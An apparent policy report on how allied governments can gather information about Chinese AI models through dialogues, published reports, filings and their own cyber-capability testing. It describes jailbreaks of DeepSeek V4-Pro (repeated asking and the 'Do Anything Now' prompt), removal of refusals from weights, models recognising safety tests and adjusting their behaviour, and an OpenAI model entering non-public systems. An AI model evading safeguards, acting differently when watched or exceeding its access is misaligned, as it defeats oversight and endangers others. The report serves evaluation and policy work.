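OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, though the company found no evidence that individual records were accessed. If a Chinese model had done this, the channel as Bessent describes it would have let Beijing warn Washington, but not Canberra. Australia would have had to rely on the Americans to pass on the warning, or find the intrusion itself.

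The Americans would probably pass on a warning that an ally's hospitals or power stations were in danger. They might be slower to share less urgent information, especially if Beijing had asked them to keep it confidential or if a leak could make China stop using the channel. Trade could also interfere, because Bessent leads the trade negotiations that the AI dialogue grew out of, and an awkward alert could arrive in the middle of a tariff deal.

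An ally that wants reliable warnings would therefore need its own arrangement with Beijing. Britain could ask for one in its existing dialogue with China, and Xiao's idea of emergency contacts would work as well between London and Beijing as between Washington and Beijing.

### Why officials learn more about policy than about models

Most of the people who attend these meetings work on policy. A Chinese regulator can explain a new rule, say which ministry wants it changed and hint at what will come next. For example, China finalised three national standards for generative AI security in April 2025, less than a month before the British delegation arrived. An early technical document had mentioned deception, self-replication and help with making malware or biological and chemical weapons. The final standards left these risks out and focused on 31 others, such as discrimination and breaches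 of "core socialist values". A British official could have asked why, and even a guarded answer would have been useful.

The same regulator would find it much harder to answer a question about DeepSeek's next model. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which the people who know how to test frontier models often have little political power and the officials with power often cannot judge the models. China has no agency with clear responsibility for assessing the risks of frontier AI, so an official may not know what an unreleased model can do. The developers know, but the Chinese list of institutions at the 2025 dialogue with Britain included no developers.

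Visiting delegations have a similar weakness, because a diplomat who hears a stray remark about a training method may not realise that it matters. UK AISI staff could have been in Beijing in 2025, since the institute is part of the British technology department, but the published lists do not mention them. The United States could send CAISI, which has the most experience of model testing in the American government, but Asia Society warns that CAISI's assessments of Chinese models make its presence awkward.

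### Visibility or theatre?

Some former American officials think talks are worth having even if they produce no agreement. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that she argued refusing to talk would cut the United States off from China's successes, failures and weak points.

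Chu reasonably argues that published summaries of talks tend to leave out useful information. Diplomats don't put their best information in a press release, so a bland readout is only weak evidence that a meeting revealed little. Repeated meetings also show who has influence, which ministries disagree and which questions make Chinese officials uncomfortable. An outsider would struggle to learn any of this from papers or downloaded models.

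But Chu also said that the United States could use what it learned to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials can read those remarks and will prepare their delegations accordingly. Hostile moves around the talks give them another reason to be cautious. Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, although Xiao had advised both governments in September not to impose new restrictions just before a dialogue.

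A staged exchange could leave a government worse informed. If Chinese officials describe careful testing that their visitors cannot check, the visitors may go home reassured and put off work on their own defences. Governments can reduce this risk by asking for details they can verify, such as which institution tested a released model and what method it used. They could then run the same test on the downloaded weights.

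On balance, Chu's argument is convincing for policy and intentions, where the talks provide information that is hard to get elsewhere, but little public evidence supports it for capabilities. Talks are probably worth funding as a way to understand Chinese officials, but they probably won't give governments early warning of the next Kimi.

### What unofficial experts add

Researchers and former officials from both countries also meet without representing their governments, in what diplomats call Track II dialogues. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, writes that these groups and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, already discuss many of the technical questions that governments have yet to take up.

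Singapore has become one venue for these exchanges. In 2025 more than 100 experts from around the world contributed to the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. The committee that drafted it included Xue Lan, the cabinet adviser who belongs to CnAISDA, and Zhang Ya-Qin, another prominent Chinese scholar. A week of drafting with such people can show an allied government which risks Chinese experts take seriously and where they disagree among themselves.

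Experts can be franker than officials. Xiao publicly criticised Beijing for not setting out an agenda for the new dialogue, and a foreign ministry spokesperson is unlikely to make such a criticism. Experts also understand the technology better than most diplomats. But a professor may know no more about an unreleased Moonshot model than a foreign customer does, and a professor who does know more may not be free to say so. Experts also cannot commit the Chinese government to anything.

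These contacts are also shrinking. Xiao says that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet and need to be able to do so without worrying about future travel or trouble for their institutions. The proposed remedy is to meet online or in third countries. Allied governments could help cheaply by hosting meetings and issuing visas, and their own experts would then attend.

### The Manchester Compact

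Britain has proposed a route to disclosure that would not go through Washington. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact's aims include independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents.

China belongs to the G20, so a G20 compact signed by China could give allied governments their own claim to information about Chinese incidents. Negotiators would have to settle questions that Washington and Beijing have left open, above all what counts as an incident and who must be told. They would also have to decide whether companies report to every member or only to their home government. If the compact followed the Seoul commitments and let companies share details only with their home governments, Britain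 would still have to ask Beijing for what Chinese developers had reported.

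## What do Chinese papers and company filings disclose?

Chinese AI developers publish far more about their models than Chinese officials tell visiting delegations. Their technical reports describe how a model works and how it was trained, often in enough detail for engineers elsewhere to copy parts of the design. Stock-exchange filings add audited accounts, and a state-linked institute publishes some safety results. Any government with people who can read this material can use it. But companies decide what goes into their reports and tend to leave out what governments most want to know.

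### What a technical report contains

Developers usually publish a technical report alongside a new model, without outside review. In its report on V3, the model underneath R1, DeepSeek (2024) gives four main kinds of information:

- **Design.** V3 is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, or experts, and send each token to only eight of them, plus one that handles every token. So V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token.
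- **Amount of data.** DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.
- **Chips and time.** The training ran on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules.
- **Benchmark scores.** DeepSeek compares V3 with rival models on dozens of tests.

Anyone who downloads the weights can check the model's design, and outsiders can rerun the benchmarks, but they have to rely on DeepSeek's own account of the data and chips it used.

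DeepSeek describes the training data in a few sentences, saying that it had a higher share of mathematics and programming than the previous model's data and included more languages besides English and Chinese. DeepSeek does not list the websites, books or datasets, so a reader cannot tell whether the data included private information or the output of American models. It reports the experiments that supported its choices, but not the training runs it abandoned. The 2,048 chips made up the cluster for this one model, and the company may have owned many more.

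The V3 report also has no section on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone attack a network or make a weapon. Chinese law gives developers little reason to include one. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, summarises an interview with the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan in its issue *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Zhang says China does not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government. Chinese officials may therefore receive safety information that developers do not publish.

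### Do the V3 figures add up?

Readers can check DeepSeek's figures against one another. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3's training.

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. That is 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each H800 must have averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 35% of its 16-bit peak of about 9.9 × 10^14. Chips run well below their peak in training because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Meta reported 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, so 35% is plausible.

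The other figures are also consistent. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.664 million. On 2,048 chips, that would take 54 days, which matches the company's statement that pre-training took less than two months.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a count of 250 billion operations per token, slightly higher than the 222 billion from the rule of thumb. The difference probably comes from attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. By the paper's count, the chips ran at about 39% of peak. This calculation is more careful, but it isn't independent evidence, because Zhao and the other researchers work for DeepSeek.

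Consistent figures can still be false, because a careful company could invent them. The test is also fairly loose. DeepSeek did most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the chip's speed, so the same chip-hours could have covered perhaps 50% more training without looking odd. The arithmetic would reveal a large lie, such as a claim to have trained V3 in a tenth of the time, because the chips would have had to run faster than their maximum speed. An outside team could also time DeepSeek's published code on similar chips, which would show whether the speed was achievable but not how many tokens DeepSeek used.

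### What did the $5.6 million pay for?

The best-known number in the report comes from multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (teaching the model to follow instructions and reason) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
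| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek states that this covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and test runs. Some of those tests were large. For one comparison, the company trained models with 229 billion parameters on 540 billion tokens, and by the same formula each used about 2% as much compute as the main run. That is a small share, but DeepSeek published only some of its experiments.

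The figure also leaves out salaries, the price of the chips, and the cost of training the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. At an illustrative $25,000 each, the 2,048 chips alone would cost about $51 million. So $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate of the cost of renting chips for the final run, for someone who already had the design, the data and the staff. In January 2025, many people mistook it for the cost of building the model from scratch.

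### What the Nature paper added

The first version of the R1 paper, in January 2025, gave no figures for cost or hardware, as Heise's *Deepseek-R1* points out. DeepSeek supplied them when *Nature* reviewed the paper. The final version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 17 September with a long supplement.

According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the supplement puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Reuters' *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025) adds that DeepSeek used 512 H800s and had not previously released an estimate for R1. At the V3 report's price of $2 an hour, $294,000 would buy 147,000 chip-hours, which is about 12 days on 512 chips and about 5% of the chip-hours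 used for V3. An allied government would have found it useful to know in January that someone who already had V3 could add strong reasoning quickly and cheaply.

The paper also contains more about safety than the V3 report. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can get R1 to produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning can make such plans more workable. They also warn that further training can weaken a public model's protections. In their tests, they rated R1's own safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024. They rated it much better with an outer "risk control system", which someone who downloads the weights and runs them alone does not get.

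Peer review made these claims somewhat more reliable. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of the reviewers, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide*. But he thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the models. Reviewers can question a method and ask for missing details, but they don't normally inspect a company's chip logs or accounts. The details also came eight months after the model.

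### Has disclosure grown or shrunk?

DeepSeek's later report on V4, the family that came before V4.1, describes a larger model, V4-Pro, and a smaller one, V4-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026).

| | V3 report | V4 report (V4-Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Chips used for training | 2,048 H800s | Not stated |
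| Chip-hours and cost | 2.788 million hours, $5.576 million | Not stated |
| Problems in training | No serious ones | Repeated instability, with two remedies |
| Dangerous-capability tests | No section | No section |

DeepSeek has become more open about its engineering. It admits that V4's training repeatedly became unstable, that restarting from an earlier point in training did not fix this permanently, and that it does not fully understand why its two remedies work. It also estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning trails the leading closed models by about three to six months. These admissions are more believable than DeepSeek's claims about its strengths, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

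Claims about performance need closer reading. DeepSeek's V4-Pro passed 67% of the tasks on an in-house coding test, against 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The test had only 30 tasks, so the two models were one task apart, and DeepSeek chose the tasks from its own engineers' work.

DeepSeek now discloses less about the computing resources it uses, which matter most to governments studying export controls. Readers can still estimate V4-Pro's pre-training compute at about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times that of V3. At V3's training speed, this would have taken 2,048 H800s about 160 days. But DeepSeek does not report chip-hours, so readers cannot check the V4-Pro estimate as they could for V3. Nor does it disclose whether it used H800s, newer Nvidia chips or Huawei's. The company says it tested part of its software on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, which suggests that it wants V4 to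 run on Ascend but does not show which chips DeepSeek used to train it.

The compute estimate for V4-Pro is 3% below the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The rule of thumb leaves out attention, which added about an eighth to the count for V3. It also leaves out post-training, for which DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and then taught V4 from their outputs. Including either could put V4-Pro over the threshold, so the report alone gives the AI Office good grounds to ask DeepSeek for the exact figure.

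The report does not explain why DeepSeek dropped the chip figures. The company may have been responding to the attention V3's cost received, or to Washington's closer scrutiny of how Chinese companies get chips. Two reports from one developer cannot show whether Moonshot or Z.ai has made the same change.

### Prospectuses, newspapers and job advertisements

Z.ai and MiniMax each had to publish a prospectus before listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. A prospectus contains several years of audited accounts and a long list of risks to the business. Its figures are more reliable than those in a technical report because the directors can face legal action over false statements.

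Z.ai's prospectus shows that it spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, roughly seven times its revenue, and that most of the money went on computing power. A government can use such figures to judge how long a company could keep paying for larger models without new investors. They are less helpful on chips, because a bill for rented computing does not show which chips the company used or where they were.

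Analysts also need to understand accounting to interpret the companies' accounts correctly. MiniMax lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025 on revenue of about $53 million, but much of the loss came from a change in the book value of its preferred shares. An analyst who treated the whole loss as AI spending would greatly overestimate the company's budget.

Unlisted companies, such as DeepSeek, publish no such accounts. Alibaba has long been listed, but its accounts cover shopping and cloud services as well as Qwen.

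Chinese newspapers and business sites sometimes report what research papers and company filings leave out. Yicai's advance details of GLM-5.5 and the MiniMax founder's remarks about computing power are useful leads. But companies can plant flattering stories before a launch or a fundraising round, and editors in China have to consider what the authorities will allow.

Job advertisements can show what a company plans to do next. A developer that suddenly advertised for twenty engineers to move training software to Ascend chips would probably be preparing to train on them. One advertisement proves little, because companies also advertise jobs they never fill. Research papers can also show who has worked at a company and who has left. Guo and colleagues name well over 100 authors and give new addresses for several who have left, including one at the trading firm Citadel Securities in Hong Kong.

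### CAICT's safety tests

CAICT, the state-linked institute that belongs to CnAISDA, has published some of the most detailed Chinese evidence on misuse. In 2025 it tested 15 open coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China gives the main results. People without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks to get round their safeguards, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose. A national cyber agency could use these figures as an early warning about Chinese coding models in general.

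The results are much less useful for judging a particular model, because CAICT mostly leaves out the names. Eleven of the 15 models were medium or high risk, and only six of the 15 came from DeepSeek and Z.ai, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk. Readers can't tell from the totals which of Alibaba's models these were, or who made the two high-risk models.

CAICT occasionally names a model. It worked with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on "sensitive categories". ChinAI also quotes a finding that harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model tripled under attack, but CAICT identifies that model only as one released in 2025.

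Anonymity probably helps CAICT get companies to take part. In its 2026 round, companies register their own models for testing and receive certificates afterwards, and fewer might do so if CAICT published bad results under their names. CAICT's interests also differ from those of a Western safety institute. Its report notes that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic law and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks. AI Safety in China expressed surprise that the report did not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, which CAICT's president had earlier called important.

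### Who reads all this?

A small number of people outside government do much of the public translation work. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes the ChinAI newsletter. Concordia AI covers safety policy and research, and DigiChina at Stanford and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University translate policy documents. In Europe, the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin analyses Chinese sources, and BBC Monitoring follows foreign media. Governments have their own analysts, but publish little about how many of them read Chinese AI papers.

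Ding is open about the limits of this work. He concluded that CAICT's tests were getting narrower, then found that he had missed the coding assessments. When he wrote about CAICT's 2025 report, he had read only half of it. He also has a university job, and he describes his newsletter as "sometimes" weekly. A government that relies on a few such people will get good work, but with gaps and delays that it may not notice.

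Language is less of an obstacle than it seems. DeepSeek publishes its main technical reports in English, and Hong Kong prospectuses are available in English and Chinese. Machine translation can give an official the gist of a newspaper article in seconds, though it is less reliable on ambiguous terms such as *anquan* ("safety" or "security"). Technical expertise is probably scarcer than knowledge of Chinese. DeepSeek's V4 report runs to more than 50 pages of dense engineering, and a fluent Chinese speaker without technical training would be unlikely to notice that it no longer gives chip-hours.

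A larger team can also look for patterns across thousands of documents. For *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues combined Chinese policy papers, scientific articles, patents and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found that after the American chip controls of 2022, Chinese research shifted towards methods that need less computing power. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers also increased their copying of language-model projects on GitHub much more than American developers did. The study cannot prove that the controls caused either change, but a ministry tracking the same data could have noticed Chinese researchers' work on efficiency without waiting for a company to announce a cheap model.

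Jin and colleagues found that Chinese models appear often in research by American companies but hardly ever in American patents. They suggest that companies use the models but avoid naming them in legal documents. An analyst who read only the patents would wrongly conclude that American industry ignored Qwen and DeepSeek.

Smaller allies could divide this work among themselves, since public documents aren't subject to the secrecy rules that slow intelligence sharing. One country could follow company filings while another reads the engineering papers, and each could publish its translations for the others.

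## What can a government learn by testing a Chinese model itself?

Chinese developers' technical reports contain little about dangerous capabilities, such as how well a model can attack a computer network. A government can test a released model itself to measure how it performs on particular tasks and whether its safeguards hold. But a test only establishes a minimum level of capability, because a model that fails may still succeed for an attacker with better tools or more patience, and the developer may have a stronger unreleased version.

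### How a test works

The members of the International Network agreed on some good practice at a meeting in San Diego in 2025, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises. Testers should decide beforehand what they want to find out, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and look for faults in their own results. For a government testing a Chinese model's hacking skills, the work has roughly six steps:

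1. Get access, either by downloading the weights or by sending prompts to a service that runs the model. Testers usually do this through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software talk to the service directly.
2. Host the model, if they have the weights, and check that it works as well as the developer's own version.
3. Elicit its best performance. Elicitation means the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. In a hacking test, the model needs at least a way to run commands and submit attack code.
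4. Run public tasks, which other testers can repeat, and private ones, which the model is less likely to have seen in training.
5. Give the same tasks to reference models, whose abilities the testers already know.
6. Read the logs for errors, repeat the tasks where possible and report how uncertain the results are.

### What the weights add

Chinese developers often open a new model's service before they publish its weights. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while it strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot did much the same with K3.1 Pro in October, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. In the first days after a launch, a foreign government without a special arrangement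 has the same access as any other customer.

The developer can log every prompt, so a government that sends its secret test tasks to Moonshot's service may be giving them away. The developer could also change the model during testing, or recognize the customer and make the model more cautious. No public evidence shows that a Chinese developer has done this to a safety institute. A government can avoid these risks by running the weights on its own machines, a point Just Security makes about American users.

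Weights also allow testers to do what an attacker would do. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that people who have the weights can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Testers can remove the refusals and measure the skills they hid. They can also train the model further on hacking exercises, to estimate what a criminal group might be able to do with it after a few weeks' work. UK AISI got past the safeguards of DeepSeek's V4-Pro without either method, by asking again when the model occasionally refused a task.

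Access through a service is enough to test a model's safeguards. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, got past V4-Pro's safeguards with "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old prompt that tells a model to ignore its safety training. The same prompt failed against Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

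Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that even a model's weights do not reveal its training data or development history.

### What does it cost to run a very large model?

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. All of them normally have to be in memory, even if the model uses only a fraction of them for each token. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill 20 chips. Servers usually hold eight chips, so testers would have to rent three servers, with the spare memory used for the model's computations. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, the 24 chips would cost about $52,000 a month. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce the number of servers to two, but the testers would have to check that the compression hadn't made the model worse.

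Most governments could afford to test a Chinese model themselves. They would probably find it harder to hire engineers who can run the model properly and people who can design good tests.

Using a service costs much less. At the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated network attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens, costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Other companies also host open models once the weights are released. On 27 July, Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering K3, most at Moonshot's price. A government could choose a provider in a friendly country, which would keep its test tasks from Moonshot but not from the host.

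### The Kimi K3 assessment

The best-known allied test of a Chinese model is the joint assessment of K3's hacking skills by UK AISI and CAISI. They published it on 23 July, a week after K3's launch and before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The assessment used two main tests.

Carnegie Mellon University developed the first, a public benchmark called ExploitBench. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to write attack code that gets as far as it can through a series of stages, and it earns credit for getting part of the way. Early stages include crashing the program, and later ones include reading and changing its memory and controlling which instruction it runs next. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker likes.

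The second was "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The table adds more exact ExploitBench scores from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) and GLM-5.2's code execution result from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
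| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | Not stated | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts |

K3 ranked clearly between GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June, and the best American models. It could often start an attack on V8 but never finish one. It did relatively better in the network, where the designers had built in a path for an attacker to find. A government could reasonably conclude that K3 was a bigger threat to small, badly maintained networks than to up-to-date browsers.

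These numbers are imprecise because the samples are small. At the standard 95% confidence level, one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%, so the two ranges overlap. The average number of steps is better evidence of a gap because it also includes the failed attempts. If the 41 flaws were a random sample of similar ones, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

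Testers also choose how to describe success. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks "at least once". By that standard, K3 passed The Last Ones. Counting this way makes sense if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but it exaggerates the danger if the first failure would set off an alarm.

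### How did the testers get access to K3?

UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests, citing "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They did not explain what this meant or how they had accessed the model.

The testers most likely used Moonshot's own service. On the day of the launch, Willison wrote that K3 was available through Moonshot's website and API, and that Moonshot had promised to release the weights later. UK AISI also said that month that it intended to test K3 once the weights were public, which suggests it didn't have them yet. If every prompt went to Moonshot, the testers had a good reason to hold back their most sensitive tasks. But they did run The Last Ones, one of UK AISI's own tests, so concern about secrecy can't have ruled out every test of that kind. A new and busy service might also have been too slow or too limited for the full set of tests. Moonshot or another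 company could have given the institutes special access, though none of them has announced it.

Moonshot has since released the weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed reports. The two institutes updated their page on 12 August, but it still describes a selective set of tests, and the main scores match those in the July press reports. UK AISI does not appear to have published a fuller test of K3 since then. The assessment was useful because it was quick, but it was a first look at one kind of skill.

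### How many months behind?

UK AISI also estimates how far open models trail closed ones. It looks for an earlier closed model that did about as well as the open one on the same tests, then counts the months between their releases. For the 2026 estimate, it used its simulated networks and 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, with five attempts at each task.

| Open model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
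|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

UK AISI's figure of four to seven months comes from these results. It fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which trailed by more than seven months in the network. UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In CAISI's own tests, reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2's hacking skills were also level with those of Opus 4.6.

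The estimate has some weak points. Only eight of the 70 short tasks are at expert level, where the most worrying skills are. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model that gets stuck may lack hacking skill or may have lost track of a long plan.

A gap in months is also a poor guide when the leading models suddenly improve. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April 2026, and UK AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would match them. A partial answer came in September, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but other testers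 have also found that GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than earlier open models.

### Tests of other abilities and risks

Cyber tests can give a misleading picture of a model's general ability. K3 ranked near the top on general benchmarks in July but scored less than half as much as the best American models on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's models, which would have taught it little about hacking because their safeguards block advanced hacking requests. This is unconfirmed, but Moonshot has said that it held back K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, so a government that tested only those skills would probably underestimate the model's general ability.

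The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded research on a different question, whether Chinese models spread Beijing's views. The China Media Project, a research group, carried out the study and is responsible for its conclusions. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies in several languages. Some were Chinese originals and others were foreign products built on them. The researchers found none completely free of "information guidance", the Chinese authorities' term for steering public opinion.

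The study also shows a limit of modifying the weights. Some developers had published "abliterated" versions of DeepSeek's model, altered to stop refusing sensitive questions. These versions answered, but their answers still contained official narratives. So a ministry that wants to build a public chatbot on a Chinese model should check the content of the model's answers about China, not only whether it refuses. The study is qualitative, so it is better at showing what such guidance looks like than at measuring how often it occurs.

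Concordia AI runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, and allied governments can read its findings without running tests themselves. In May 2026 it reported that models were getting better at resisting misuse, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026), the platform reported in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed an important threshold. The August report came less than a month after the launch of version 2.0 of the platform. A government should check how much of the rise came from changes in the method before treating it as a sudden jump in danger.

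### Weak elicitation

Testers can easily mistake a badly set up test for a weak model. Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly did so in October 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). When the institute first ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

This was odd, because others had reported that GLM-5.3 was good at hacking. The staff read the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the grading tool, so any attack code it had written there earned no points. They changed three settings in the software that passes tasks to the model. Two kept the model's earlier reasoning available to it as it worked, and the third explicitly switched on its reasoning mode. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. If the institute had stopped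 after the first run, it would have told the Japanese government that the new model was worse at hacking than the old one, when with the corrected settings it scored more than twice as high.

The corrected result is close to those of other testers. Z.ai reported about 8.7 points and CAISI about 9.8, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made only one. The Japanese test cost an estimated $679 in usage fees for GLM-5.3 and took about 74 hours of running time, so even a small institute could afford to repeat it.

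GLM-5.2 scored 17.5% in the first Japanese run, 21% in the second and 24.4% in the British-American test, all on the same benchmark. Differences of a few points between institutes therefore mean little. GLM-5.3's corrected score of 52% is far enough above K3's 32% that the difference is probably real. GLM-5.3 also achieved arbitrary code execution on seven tasks, while K3 did so on none.

UK AISI says its method probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did not tailor its setup to them. The same could be true of the K3 assessment, which the testers completed within a week. But a fault as serious as the Japanese one is unlikely, since K3 got through the whole network once.

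Tests can also underestimate the reference models. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. The Japanese institute gave Claude Opus 4.8 only 5.22 points, well below GLM-5.3, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's safeguards lowered the score. A government with only a customer's access could wrongly conclude that a Chinese model had overtaken an American one because the American model's safeguards made it refuse the test tasks.

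Even a sound result can go out of date within weeks. On 2 October the Japanese institute reported that advanced attack skills had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had been out since August. By the end of the month it had published much higher scores for GLM-5.3.

### Test questions seen in training

A model may also do well because it has seen the answers. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, as are many of the related fixes, analyses and pieces of attack code. The Japanese institute warns that a model may have seen this material in training, and that the scores can't show whether it remembered a solution or worked one out. The difference hardly matters for an attack on an unpatched browser, but a model that relied on memory would be much less useful against a flaw that nobody had written about.

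There is no direct proof that this inflated the scores of K3 or GLM-5.3, and outsiders can't search the developers' secret training data. Zvi Mowshowitz gives indirect evidence in *On Kimi K3*, where he judges that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use. That is one commentator's opinion, and a developer can also produce that gap by training a model on similar problems without using the test questions.

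The main remedy for test tasks appearing in a model's training data is to use private tasks. Testers can also use flaws that became known after the developer finished training, or change the details of a public task and see whether the score drops. They have to keep the new tasks off the developer's service, or the developer may train its next model on them.

### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell when they are being tested. In June 2026 Neo Research published results from a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where someone threatens its goals or plans to shut it down. The researchers measured how often each model recognised the test and adjusted its behaviour. According to The Next Web, Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM-5.1 39% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 17%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese models.

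A low score is not necessarily reassuring. V4-Pro recognised in its written reasoning that the situation was fictional. The researchers attributed its low score to weaker reasoning, which kept it from acting consistently on what it had noticed. If they are right, the problem will get worse as Chinese models improve.

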